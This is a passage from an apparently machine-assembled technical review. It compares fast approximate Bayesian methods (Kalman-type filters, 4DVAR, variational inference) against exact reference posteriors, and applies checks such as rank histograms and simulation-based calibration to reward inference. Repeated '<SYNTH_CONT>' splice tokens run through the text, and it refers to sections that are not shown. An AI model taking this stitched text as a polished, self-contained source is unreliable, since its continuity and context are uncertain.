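The next forecast starts from this result. Suppose the model multiplies the temperature by 0.9, adds 1, and has random errors with a variance of 0.5. The new forecast has a mean of 0.9 × 12.4 + 1 = 12.16 and a variance of 0.9² × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.15. A linear function of a normal variable is normal, and so is the product of two normal densities, so the cycle can repeat forever without approximation. The same reasoning works with many unknowns, except that P and R become matrices. Rudolf Kalman published the method in 1960, four years before he asked how to recover a controller's cost function from its decisions. Some researchers now use Kalman filters to learn rewards.

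The new variance doesn't depend on the reading. A faulty thermometer reading of 30 °C would move the estimate to 26 °C but leave the variance at 0.8. *Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) shows this weakness on a simple linear problem with occasional outliers. Methods that assume normal errors gave reasonable point estimates there but could give the wrong uncertainty.

### Four approximations for nonlinear models

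Air and water follow nonlinear equations. For example, if the current state is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model squares it, the next state is never negative and has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. No normal distribution describes it well, and the Kalman formulas no longer give the exact answer. The practical methods differ mainly in how they get the forecast variance.

3DVAR, which came from the UK Met Office in 1986, runs the best estimate through the full nonlinear model but uses the same covariance matrix at every update. Law and Stuart also tested a related method, the Fourier diagonal filter, which takes its covariance from a simple linear model fitted to the long-run statistics of the flow.

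4DVAR uses all the observations in a time window together. It searches for the initial state u that minimises

I(u) = ½ Σ ‖y_k − Ψ_k(u)‖² / γ² + ½ ‖u − m₀‖²_C

where Ψ_k(u) is the state the model reaches from u by the time of observation k, and γ is the standard deviation of the observation noise. The last term measures the distance from the prior mean m₀, relative to the prior covariance C. The minimiser is the peak of the posterior, so 4DVAR by itself provides no uncertainty. Law and Stuart added the curvature at the peak, which makes it a Laplace approximation, and carried the result forward in time. Forecasters usually can't afford this step and use a constant covariance instead.

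The extended Kalman filter replaces the model with a straight-line approximation at the current estimate. In the squaring example, the slope at 0 is 0, so the filter would predict a next state of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. The method works well only if the model is nearly straight over the range of plausible states. It also needs two extra calculations for every unknown at each step. Law and Stuart therefore tracked only the directions with the most variance, usually 100, which captured over 99% of the covariance.

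The ensemble Kalman filter runs a collection of states through the full model and calculates the forecast mean and covariance from the results. It then corrects each member using its own copy of the observation with random noise added. Without this noise, the spread would be too small. In the temperature example, moving every member 80% of the way towards the same reading would leave a variance of 0.2² × 4 = 0.16. The added noise contributes 0.8² × 1 = 0.64, which brings the total to the correct 0.8.

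In a flow with 1,000 unknowns, an ensemble of 100 members has no spread in most directions of the state space. A larger ensemble reduces this problem, but it makes the filter exact only if the model is linear and the errors are Gaussian. In *The Mean Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2022), Carrillo, Hoffmann and colleagues gave the first analysis of the filter's accuracy outside that case. They proved that with infinitely many members the error is small if the problem is close enough to Gaussian. *Statistical accuracy of the ensemble Kalman filter in the near-linear setting* (2025) extends such bounds to finite ensembles.

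### A reference posterior for a stirred fluid

Law and Stuart simulated a fluid in a two-dimensional square box. Fluid that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one, and a fixed pattern of force keeps it moving. The Navier–Stokes equations, which weather models also build on, determine how the velocity u changes:

du/dt + νAu + F(u) = f

Here f is the force, νAu is friction within the fluid, and F(u) is the nonlinear part, which describes how the flow carries itself along. The problem's difficulty depends on the viscosity ν. At ν = 0.1, friction dominates and the flow settles into a steady pattern. At ν = 0.01, the flow is strongly chaotic, so small differences between two starting states grow quickly. The program represents the flow as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions, with up to about 1,000 active. The standard test models in the field were much smaller.

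The observations are measurements of the whole velocity field at regular intervals, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.04. The prior on the initial state is normal. Since the model has no random errors, the initial state determines every later state. Law and Stuart could therefore sample initial states by MCMC and run each one forward to the final time, which gave draws from the exact posterior for the final state.

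Their sampler is designed for problems with many unknowns. From the current initial state u, it proposes

u* = m₀ + √(1 − β²) · (u − m₀) + βξ

where ξ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and the prior's covariance, and β sets the step size. With no data, these moves alone would reproduce the prior. The acceptance test can therefore ignore the prior and compare only how well u and u* fit the observations, so adding more fine waves to the simulation need not lower the acceptance rate.

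A million samples, at about a second each, would have taken over 11 days on one processor, so Law and Stuart ran batches in parallel. To check convergence, they compared the results from one chain of 320,000 samples with those from eight. The means differed by about 0.1% and the variances by about 1%, and Law and Stuart advise against relying on measured errors smaller than these differences. As in the membrane benchmark, the runs all started from the same point, here the 4DVAR solution, so their agreement can't rule out a distant second peak. Law and Stuart describe the posterior as having a single peak.

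### Means and variances

Law and Stuart scored each method with two relative errors:

mean error = ‖M − m‖ / ‖M‖

variance error = ‖V − v‖ / ‖V‖

M and V are the mean and variances from MCMC, and m and v are those from the fast approximate method. The variance error treats underestimates and overestimates differently. A method whose variances are all zero scores 1, and so does one whose variances are all twice the correct size. A score above 1 is possible only if some variances are too large.

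The table gives the mean error followed by the variance error, both at the final time T. The interval between observations is h. The last row shows how far the exact posterior mean was from the true flow.

| Method | Steady, h = 0.2, T = 2 | Chaotic, h = 0.02, T = 0.2 | Chaotic, h = 0.2, T = 1 | Chaotic, h = 0.5, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4DVAR with curvature | 0.00005, 0.005 | 0.0013, 0.045 | 0.005, not computed | 0.008, not computed |
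| Extended Kalman | 0.00006, 0.003 | 0.006, 0.030 | 0.10, 0.28 | 0.64, 0.33 |
| Ensemble Kalman | 0.004, 0.12 | 0.035, 0.27 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.90, 0.55 |
| 3DVAR | 0.14, 109 | 0.063, 6.3 | 0.36, 3.2 | 0.46, 1.8 |
| Fourier diagonal | 0.002, 0.42 | 0.17, 29 | 0.14, 19 | 0.19, 11 |
| Exact mean to truth | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

In the steady flow, the equation is nearly linear, and 4DVAR and the extended Kalman filter match the posterior to within the reference's precision. The ensemble filter's variance error of 12% is about what chance would produce, since a variance estimated from 100 normal draws is typically off by 14%. 3DVAR's variances are over 100 times too large because it uses the prior covariance at every update, although friction has by then removed nearly all of the uncertainty.

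The chaotic flow is harder because linearisation fails as the interval grows. Law and Stuart nudged the initial state in the direction in which errors grow fastest, and compared the true growth with the linear prediction. The prediction was off by 1% after 0.02 time units, 15% after 0.2 and 42% after 0.5. The extended Kalman filter's errors follow the same pattern. 4DVAR's mean remains accurate throughout, but at T = 1 accumulated numerical errors in the derivatives made its variance impossible to compute.

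Whether a mean error of 10% or 20% counts as "fairly well" depends on the comparison, because it is small relative to the flow but can be large relative to the uncertainty. The true flow should look like a typical draw from the exact posterior, so the last row of the table is a rough measure of the posterior's width. By that measure, the extended Kalman filter's mean is about two posterior standard deviations from the correct one at h = 0.2 and about 14 away at h = 0.5. The filter's variance error is only 0.33, but intervals of roughly the right width are useless when they are centred so far from the correct mean. Means and variances therefore have to be judged together, and an error in the mean is easier to interpret in units of the posterior's standard deviation.

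The Fourier diagonal filter instead overstates the uncertainty. At h = 0.2, its mean is about three posterior standard deviations off, but its variances are about 20 times too large, so its intervals are more than four times too wide. They would probably contain the truth but give little information about it.

In the longer chaotic runs, some of the estimated means were further from the truth than the observations were, although Law and Stuart write that all of them were closer. Their own figures show that at h = 0.5, the last observation is about 30% away from the true flow, while the extended and ensemble Kalman filters are 65% and 90% away, so a forecaster would have done better to use the raw measurements.

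The ensemble filter's figures are also less certain than they look. For the chaotic flow with h = 0.2 and T = 1, one set of results gives the filter's mean error as 0.20 and a second set gives 0.074. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a different random ensemble. A comparison that involves a random method should run that method several times and report the spread of the results.

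These failures occurred even though the exact posterior for the final state was very close to normal. Konen and Nickl (2025), in *Data assimilation with the 2D Navier-Stokes equations*, have since proved that if the model is correct and observations begin at time zero, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as the number of observations grows, and its intervals have the right coverage. A normal approximation can therefore be adequate in principle, but a fast filter may still produce the wrong normal distribution. Errors can also have causes other than ensemble size. *Inaccuracy of Ensemble-Based Covariance Propagation, Beyond Sampling Error* (2025) tests ensembles on problems where the exact covariance is known, and finds that neither an ensemble nor a full matrix calculation reproduces it acceptably.

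### Variance inflation

A filter that underestimates its own uncertainty can lose track of the system altogether. Suppose that the error in a one-number forecast grows by a factor of 1.5 between observations, and that the observation noise has a variance of 1. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − K, where K is the gain, which depends on the forecast variance the filter uses. A full cycle therefore multiplies the error by 1.5(1 − K) and adds some noise from the observation.

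| Forecast variance used | Gain K | Error multiplied by | Stated variance | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 | grows without limit |
| 1.25 (exact) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

In the first row, the filter gives the observations so little weight that its error grows by 20% per cycle, while its stated variance stays at 0.20. Meteorologists call this filter divergence. *Structurally informed data assimilation in two dimensions* (2025) explains that small ensembles are prone to it because they tend to lose their spread over time. The usual remedy is variance inflation, which increases the forecast variance, for example by moving every ensemble member further from the mean. In the last row, inflation makes the filter very stable, but its error variance is a third larger than the exact filter's, and its stated variance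 is 1.5 times the correct value.

Law and Stuart used the same rule in their filters, with matrices in place of numbers. For 3DVAR, they multiplied the covariance by 100. For the ensemble filter, they increased each forecast covariance by 10% and added a multiple of the prior covariance. For the extended Kalman filter, they added variance in the directions it did not track. The table shows the results for the chaotic flow with h = 0.5 and T = 1.

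| Method | Mean error, original | Mean error, inflated | Variance error, original | Variance error, inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DVAR | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Extended Kalman | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 11 |
| Ensemble Kalman | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 4.1 |

Inflation made the filters' means more accurate but their variances less accurate. Over the short window with h = 0.02, where the original filters had not yet diverged, it made both less accurate. The ensemble filter's error in the mean rose from 0.035 to 0.17, and its error in the variance rose from 0.27 to 28.

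The inflated variances are much larger than the exact posterior's, but they may not be too large for the filter's actual errors. At h = 0.5, the ensemble filter's variances after inflation are about five times the correct size. Its mean is still nearly four posterior standard deviations from the truth, and covering an error that large would take variances about 15 times the correct size. Similarly, if a fast reward learner has a poor mean, widening its posterior until the intervals have good coverage might make it safer to use, but would take its width further from the exact posterior's. A comparison should report both coverage and closeness to the exact posterior's width, because improving one can worsen the other.

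Brett and colleagues prove that inflation can keep a 3DVAR-type filter accurate. The observations must cover enough of the large-scale waves, where errors grow, while friction removes errors in the small-scale ones. If the noise is small and the inflation large enough, the filter's error eventually falls to a fixed multiple of the noise, even from a poor starting estimate. The theorem covers only the mean, and they note that such filters capture the covariance poorly.

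The technique is still in everyday use. *Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026), on heat-driven flow, describes inflation as unavoidable and sets the amount at each step according to how much spread the last update removed. *CAR-EnKF* (2026) says that when the measurements are linear, inflation is a pragmatic device and not mathematically necessary. When they are nonlinear, the usual update can understate the posterior covariance on average, and *CAR-EnKF* replaces inflation with a term that depends on how nonlinear the measurement is.

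### What the experiment leaves out

Law and Stuart's simulation assumes a perfect model, meaning that the filters use the same equations that generated the true flow. Only the initial state is unknown. Real forecasters must also handle errors in the model, just as reward learners must handle people who do not follow the Boltzmann rule. The experiment also provides plenty of data, because it observes the velocity everywhere.

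The comparison covers only the first time window because the reference took too much computation to extend to more windows. Law and Stuart argue that errors in the first window would limit accuracy in later ones. They did not test how the results depend on the prior, whose influence fades over time but could be large in a single window.

They also did not tune the fast methods, though they expect the same conclusions to hold after tuning and for more complex models. Tuning can change a ranking. In *Improving Ensemble Filters with Flow Matching* (2026), many recent machine-learning methods did worse than a well-tuned classical filter on both the error of the mean and a score for the whole distribution.

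### Why squared error does not lead to the posterior

Newer assimilation methods learn the update step from simulated examples. It is tempting to train them to minimise the squared distance from the true state, which a simulation provides for free. In the temperature example, the posterior has a mean of 12.4 and a variance of 0.8. If a method answers with a random draw from some distribution, its expected squared error is

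0.8 + (its mean − 12.4)² + its variance

The best answer is therefore 12.4 with no spread, which scores 0.8. Draws from the exact posterior score 1.6, which is twice as bad. Training on this measure rewards an accurate mean and penalises any spread, even when it correctly represents the uncertainty.

Hammoud (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation*, works out which objective would lead to the posterior. For a candidate distribution q, it is

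average of −log p(y | x) under q + KL(q ‖ forecast)

The first term measures the fit to the observation y, and the second measures the departure from the forecast. Their sum equals KL(q ‖ posterior) plus a constant, so it is smallest when q is the posterior, if the method can represent it. If another penalty r(x) with weight λ replaces the first term, the optimal q is proportional to the forecast density times exp(−λr(x)). With the squared error (x − 13)² and λ = 1, the temperature example gives a mean of 12.67 and a variance of 0.44, which is little more than half the correct variance. Setting λ = 1/2 would give the exact posterior here, because the noise variance is 1. The stated uncertainty therefore depends on choosing the weight correctly, much as AVRIL's depends on λ.

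Hammoud applies this to a method from *Data Assimilation in Chaotic Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains a program to correct forecasts by rewarding a small root-mean-square error. The method compared well with the ensemble Kalman filter on its test problems. Hammoud disputes only that its ensembles can be treated as draws from the posterior, not that it is a useful estimator.

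There is a way to train on simulated truths without this fault. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, use the energy score, which in one dimension can take the form

average of |X − truth| − ½ · average of |X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the method's answer. Lower is better, and the second term gives credit for spread. In the temperature example, the exact posterior scores 0.50 on average and the single value 12.4 scores 0.71, so the ranking is reversed. A score is strictly proper if the correct distribution is the only one with the best expected score.

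Bach and colleagues tested this on a chaotic system whose observations cannot distinguish a state v from 1 − v, so the posterior has two peaks. Their reference was a particle filter with a million particles. It weights simulated states by how well they fit the data. The filter trained on the energy score followed both peaks with as few as ten members. An otherwise identical filter trained on its mean did not follow both, and neither did Kalman-type filters with up to 3,000 members.

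Judging reward learners only on their best estimate has the same problem. In the example where a person chooses A five times, a program that returned the exact posterior mean of 2.45 with no spread would have the lowest possible expected squared error. But it would put the probability that the person prefers B at zero instead of 1.1%, so a system set to ask the person whenever that probability exceeded 1% would not ask. The log density at the true reward, one of the measures in the gridworld test, is a strictly proper score and penalises such an answer heavily.

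Comparing returns can also miss the error. When the transition probabilities are known, the expected return of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy with the highest expected return depends only on the posterior mean. In the gridworld test, QVIRL's mean policy would have had the same return even if all its variances had been wrong. Only the cautious policies depended on the spread, and on those QVIRL fell well short of the reference.

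## Operational weather forecasting: checks used when no exact answer exists

Law and Stuart could measure each filter's errors because their simulated flow had only about 1,000 unknowns. Louppe (2026) calculates in *Inverting scientific images with deep generative models* that an hourly 14-day record of the atmosphere, with six variables at 13 pressure levels on a quarter-degree grid, contains 27 billion numbers. No weather centre can run MCMC on a problem of that size.

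The particle filter that Bach and colleagues used as a reference would not work either. In principle it approaches the exact posterior as the number of particles grows, but Calvello, Reich and Stuart (2022) note in *Ensemble Kalman Methods* that it breaks down in problems with as many dimensions as geophysical ones. To see roughly why, suppose each unknown has a normal prior with variance 1 and an instrument measures it once with a noise variance of 1. Each measurement typically cuts the effective number of particles to about 62% of what it was. After 30 such measurements, fewer than one particle in a million is still useful.

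Forecasters instead test their systems on simulated weather, where they know the truth, and on real observations, which keep arriving.

### Twin experiments

In a twin experiment, a researcher runs a model once and treats that run as the truth. *An Assessment of Ensemble Kalman Filter and Azouani-Olson-Titi Algorithms for Data Assimilation* (2024) describes the usual design. The researcher simulates measurements of the first run, starts a second run from different initial conditions, and uses the assimilation system to correct the second run with those measurements. The remaining difference between the two runs is the system's error. If both runs use the same model, the test is called an identical twin experiment. Law and Stuart's test was one, and so was the gridworld test, whose simulated people followed the assumed human model.

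Weather centres use a more elaborate version, the observing system simulation experiment, to judge an instrument before anyone builds it. Privé and Errico describe the steps in *Observing System Simulation Experiments*. A long, uncorrected model run, called the nature run, serves as the truth. The researchers calculate what all current and proposed instruments would have measured in it, add suitable errors, and feed the results into a different operational model. They then compare that model's forecasts with the nature run to see how much the new instrument improves the forecasts.

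The second model has to be different because an identical twin leaves out the forecast model's mistakes. In the one-number forecast from the discussion of variance inflation, for example, the exact filter's stated and actual error variances were both 0.56 because the test was an identical twin. If the real atmosphere instead departs from the model by a random amount with a variance of 1 in every cycle, the filter's stated error variance is still 0.56, but its actual error variance is 0.91, and its 90% intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time.

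An identical twin also understates the value of observations. In this example, each observation reduces the error variance from 1.25 to 0.56. With the model error present, and a filter that allows for it, each observation reduces the variance from 2.63 to 0.72, almost three times as large a reduction. NOAA's *Identical Twin NR* (2007) records the same concern about a University of Maryland study, in which 2% of the data produced 90% of the benefit when an ensemble filter was used to choose where to observe. The general view was that forecasts in an identical twin may start too close to the truth, so that all observations have too little effect.

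NASA recommends building the nature run and the forecast system on different models with different resolutions, because similar models, known as fraternal twins, share too many errors. Even with different models, the errors could be larger or smaller than real ones. Casey, Atlas and colleagues (2017), in *Creation of a Control Dataset and Forecast System for Global OSSEs*, therefore aim for simulated observations with realistic errors and forecasts with realistic skill. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) suggests calibrating against the corresponding experiment with real data. A centre can leave out an existing instrument's real observations, measure how much the forecasts worsen, and check that leaving out the simulated observations has a similar effect in the simulation.

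Privé and Errico (2013) ran NASA's system once with a separate nature run and once as an identical twin, and found that model error strongly affected the quality of the estimated weather. A gridworld study could make the same comparison by adding a second set of simulated people who follow a different rule. The researcher could calibrate them by adjusting them until they reverse their earlier choices as often as real people do. NASA also advises against running a simulation experiment if the simulator can't produce the phenomenon of interest. In reward inference, a simulator whose people have no habits can't be used to test how habits would affect the estimates.

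### Forecasts against new observations

Real observations provide a test that doesn't depend on any simulator. Before using a new observation, a forecaster can compare it with the forecast. Calvello and colleagues call the difference the innovation. According to *Opal.jl* (Mueller, 2026), innovations should be normally distributed with a mean of zero, which they can't be if the observations are biased. Their variance should be the forecast variance plus the noise variance. In the temperature example from the previous section, that is 4 + 1 = 5, so a gap of 3 °C is unremarkable but one of 7 °C is suspicious.

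This check would expose the filter that ignored model error, because that filter predicts an innovation variance of 2.25 and the actual variance is 4.05. However, the forecaster sees only the combined error of the forecast and the instruments, so instruments noisier than the centre assumed could produce the same excess.

Ensembles allow a more direct comparison. If the truth behaves like one more member of an ensemble of M, then over many forecasts

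average of (truth − ensemble mean)² = (1 + 1/M) · average ensemble variance

The 1/M term accounts for the error in estimating the mean from only M members. With ten members, the squared error should be 10% larger than the variance. If forecasters use observations in place of the truth, they have to add the variance of the observation noise to the right-hand side.

An ensemble can pass this test without any skill. If the climate had not changed, ten temperatures drawn at random from past records for the same date would have the right spread for their error, but they would be useless as a forecast.

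### Rank histograms

A rank histogram tests more than the average spread. For each forecast, the forecaster sorts the ensemble members and notes where the truth falls among them. With three members, the truth can fall in four positions, which are equally likely if the ensemble is correct. The table shows the expected counts in 100 forecasts when the truth and the members are normally distributed.

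| Ensemble | Below all three | Second position | Third position | Above all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Standard deviation half the right size | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Standard deviation twice the right size | 17 | 33 | 33 | 17 |
| Right spread, one standard deviation too high | 55 | 25 | 13 | 7 |

The second row is the overconfident ensemble. Its members huddle together, so the truth falls outside them 69% of the time instead of 50%, and the histogram is U-shaped. For the first three rows, the probability that the truth lies above all three members is

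1/8 + 3 · arcsin(ρ) / (4π), with ρ = V / (V + v)

where V is the variance of the truth around the centre of the forecast and v is the variance of the members. Halving the standard deviation makes v a quarter of V, so ρ = 0.8 and the result is 0.346. With 100 independent forecasts, the share outside the ensemble has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to tell 69% from 50%.

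A U shape can have other causes. If the "truth" comes from a noisy thermometer whose noise variance equals the ensemble's, even a perfect ensemble gives 30, 20, 20 and 30. Forecasters can avoid this by adding simulated noise to each member before ranking. An ensemble that is too warm in winter and too cold in summer can also produce a U shape over a whole year, even if its spread is right. Plotting the seasons separately helps to detect this.

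The same tests apply to machine-learned systems that return samples. Appa, which Louppe presented in January 2026, generates whole histories of the atmosphere that fit a set of observations. One network with 500 million parameters compresses the weather fields by a factor of 450, which would reduce the 14-day record to about 60 million numbers. A diffusion model with a billion parameters then turns random noise into plausible sequences of compressed fields, step by step, while a sampling algorithm steers it towards the observations. Louppe's slides show reconstructions of past weather but no spread or rank scores, and list rigorous validation among the next challenges. Convincing pictures are weak evidence, since an overconfident system could produce them too. Appa's developers could hold back some observations, draw many histories, and rank each held-back value among the corresponding values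 in those histories.

### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians use the same kind of histogram to test inference software. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, draw a true parameter value from the prior, simulate data from it, run the inference method, and count how many of its L posterior draws are smaller than the true value, which gives that value's rank. They repeat this many times, plot the ranks, and interpret the histogram's shape as forecasters do.

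A single simulation would not be enough. In the paper's example, an unknown μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement has a noise variance of 1. The true μ is 0 and the measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71 (the paper incorrectly gives 0.5), so the true value is about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. If a programmer mistakenly sets both variances to 10, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation becomes 2.24. The true value is then only about half a standard deviation away, so the faulty program looks better than the correct one.

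The proof that exact inference gives uniform ranks is short. Let θ be the truth and y the data. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ) · p(y | θ) = p(y) · p(θ | y)

The left-hand side describes the simulation, which draws θ first and then y. The right-hand side shows that drawing y first and then θ from the posterior would produce each pair just as often. Given y, the truth is therefore a draw from the posterior. An exact method adds L more independent draws from the same distribution, so the truth is equally likely to fall in any position among them, and each rank from 0 to L has probability 1/(L + 1). This holds for every y, so it also holds across all the simulations.

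MCMC draws are correlated, so the researcher has to keep only draws spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent, such as every tenth or hundredth. Otherwise the draws cluster, and the true value falls outside their range too often even if the sampler is correct.

Talts and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a simple linear regression. HMC passed the check, but ADVI gave strongly biased results for the slope. ADVI is the variational method that missed the rings of uncertainty in the seismic test. HMC also gave biased results for the eight-schools model in its original funnel-shaped form. It passed on the version without the funnel, which supports the *posteriordb* curators' decision to use that version for their reference draws.

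The ranks can reveal errors that a single coverage figure misses. *Generative Modeling* (2025) tests a learned posterior for an Ebola model on 2,000 simulated epidemics. Coverage was close to its stated level, but a statistical test rejected uniform ranks for at least three parameters.

### A method that ignores the data

An inference method that ignores the data and returns L draws from the prior would pass the rank check, because the true value is also a draw from the prior and so its rank is uniform. Coverage has the same weakness, as the first section noted, and AVRIL with too low a λ is a real example.

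Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, explain how such a program goes undetected. When they split the simulations into those with high and those with low measurements, the ranks were far from uniform in each half, but the errors cancelled exactly when the halves were combined. To detect the problem, they rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as on the unknowns, and they recommend the likelihood, p(y | θ). The true θ produced the data, so it tends to fit them better than a random draw from the prior does.

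The effect appears in the first section's example even with one choice between A and B instead of five. If a program returns the prior, there is a 68% chance that the true w gives the observed choice a higher probability than a random draw does, compared with 50% for exact inference. In Modrák and colleagues' test, on a problem with two unknowns and three measurements, the likelihood ranks revealed the fault after a handful of simulations.

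Checking the likelihood also revealed a posterior with the right distribution for each unknown but the wrong correlations between them. This fault matters for correlated quantities such as Q-values, and ranks of the individual unknowns can't reveal it. But the likelihood check is less sensitive to small omissions. When a program ignored one of 20 measurements, the likelihood of all the data showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations.

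A method can also pass simulation-based calibration and still learn very little from the data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, ran this check on a problem close to reward inference, in which a decision-maker's beliefs, utilities and consistency are estimated from choices under a softmax rule. In 999 simulations, the ranks for all three were consistent with uniformity. The choices determined consistency well, but the posterior for beliefs and utilities barely narrowed. This was the correct result, because a choice depends only on the two combined.

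Errors in different parts of the prior can also cancel. A method might overestimate rewards for cautious people and underestimate them for reckless ones, yet have uniform ranks overall. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) draws truths from the posterior given the real data, rather than the prior. It then simulates further data from each truth and runs the inference on the real and simulated data together. The truths should again have uniform ranks. This test is more relevant for a reward learner that has already watched someone for a week, because it examines only reward functions that are plausible for that person.

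*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses such simulations both to check a method's intervals and to correct them. Correcting them could make a fast method safer, but testing the corrected intervals on the same simulations would no longer be fair.

### Running the test on reward inference

The 8 × 8 boards of the gridworld test would suit simulation-based calibration if the exits no longer depended on the rewards. The prior leaves out that link, so even an exact method could fail. A workable procedure is:

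1. Choose the exits at random, then draw all 64 rewards from the prior.
2. Solve the planning problem and simulate demonstrations as in the original test.
3. Run the method and take 99 independent draws from its posterior.
4. Record the truth's rank among the draws for each quantity of interest.
5. Repeat this on 1,000 boards and group the 100 possible ranks into 20 bins. Each bin should contain about 50 boards, give or take seven.

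The quantities should include the likelihood of the demonstrations, the rewards of one square near the start and one far from it, the difference in reward between two neighbouring squares, and the return of a fixed plan that crosses many squares. The 64 ranks from one board are not independent, so pooling them would make chance patterns look significant.

The lowest and highest ranks test the tails. The true return of the fixed plan should be lower than all 99 draws on about ten boards out of 1,000, with a standard error of three. If this happened on 30 boards, the method would be badly underestimating the risk of a poor outcome. QVIRL's 90% intervals had almost exactly the right coverage in the gridworld test, but that result is weak evidence about the outermost 1%.

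ValueWalk should be tested first. At about 0.75 seconds per effective sample, 99 draws on each of 1,000 boards would take around 21 hours on one machine, plus the time each chain needs to settle. That is far less than the nine days estimated earlier for 10,000 draws on each of 100 boards, and the test would check the reference itself without a second sampler. If ValueWalk failed, the fault could be in the sampler, the simulator or the code for the prior. If it passed and QVIRL failed, the cause would almost certainly be QVIRL's approximations. The test would not show how far QVIRL was from the exact posterior on any particular board, so the long reference runs would still be needed.

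### Weather arrives, but values do not

A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's temperature can measure it tomorrow. Each day adds another rank to the histogram, and a wrong model eventually produces visible errors.

Researchers can test a reward learner's predictions of choices in the same way. Bajgar and colleagues did this with demonstrations they had held back from training. On the video game Pong, the log-probability of the expert's actions was −2.09 under QVIRL, −8.79 under AVRIL and −12.43 under IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the Q-values. QVIRL was clearly the best of the three, but if these are averages per action, it did worse than guessing uniformly among Pong's six actions, which would score −1.79. IQ-Learn nevertheless played slightly better than QVIRL, averaging 20.0 points against 19.7. Neither the log-probabilities nor the game scores directly test the learned rewards.

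Some differences between reward functions never affect choices, and there the posterior simply repeats the prior. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad (2026), in *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence*, study the equivalent problem in imaging, where an instrument is blind to some features of what it measures. They prove that no amount of data from that instrument can reveal a wrong prior about those features. Simulation-based calibration can't either, because it draws its truths from the same prior. If the prior is centred correctly, a stated 90% interval for such a feature contains the truth with probability

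2Φ(1.645 · s / s*) − 1

where s is the standard deviation that the prior assumes, s* is the true one, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s at half of s*, the interval contains the truth only 59% of the time, and every check in this section that relies on simulated truths from the prior or on new data from the same instrument would still pass.

Siahkoohi and Alemohammad can correct such intervals using a few cases where the truth is known, such as an occasional complete scan. Nobody has a comparably complete record of a person's values. A researcher could ask people directly how much they value something, but their answers are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires another human model.

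## Bayesian neural networks: long sampling runs as a reference

The unknowns so far have had a meaning of their own, such as the reward of a square or the stiffness of a cell. Modern reward models are neural networks, and their unknowns are weights, the numbers that multiply signals as they pass from one layer to the next. A single weight means very little by itself, and even a small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of them. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior on its weights w, which the training data D turn into a posterior. Its prediction for an input x is an average over that posterior:

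p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Researchers approximate the integral by averaging the predictions of sampled networks. In 2021, a team at New York University and Google ran HMC on whole networks to get samples good enough to judge faster methods by. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still treats these runs as the gold standard. On corrupted images, however, their predictions were worse than those of the faster methods.

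### HMC on whole networks

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used two networks. ResNet-20, with about 270,000 weights, sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) or 100 (CIFAR-100). CNN-LSTM classifies film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. The team left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering the training images, because it would have made the likelihood random.

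Most samplers for neural networks estimate each gradient from a small batch of training examples, which biases the samples. Izmailov and colleagues used all the training data at every step. They set the length of each HMC path to πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior were a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the ball in the HMC simulation would swing back and forth with period 2πα, and after a quarter of a period its position would no longer depend on where it started. With a prior variance of 1/5, the path length is 0.702, which takes 70,248 steps at a step size of 0.00001. Each step needs a full pass through 40,960 training images.

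For CIFAR-10 they ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The total is

3 × 290 × 70,248 ≈ 61 million passes

through the training data, where ordinary training takes 500. On 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, each sample took about an hour. The review classifier was cheaper, at 105 seconds per sample, and the team kept 1,200 samples. Both totals are far below the 10,000 nearly independent draws that *posteriordb* requires.

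### R-hat for weights and for predictions

R-hat compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. If each chain has N samples, W is the average variance within a chain and b is the variance of the chain means, the usual form is

R-hat = √( (N − 1)/N + b/W )

When the chains sample the same distribution, b is tiny and the result is close to 1. Izmailov and colleagues used an older version of the formula without the square root. Their cut-off of 1.1 corresponds to about 1.04 on the usual scale. At that value, the means of the three chains typically differ from their average by about a quarter of the within-chain standard deviation.

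R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Most weights also showed no sign of poor mixing, but some had very large R-hat values, so the chains were clearly sampling different regions of weight space.

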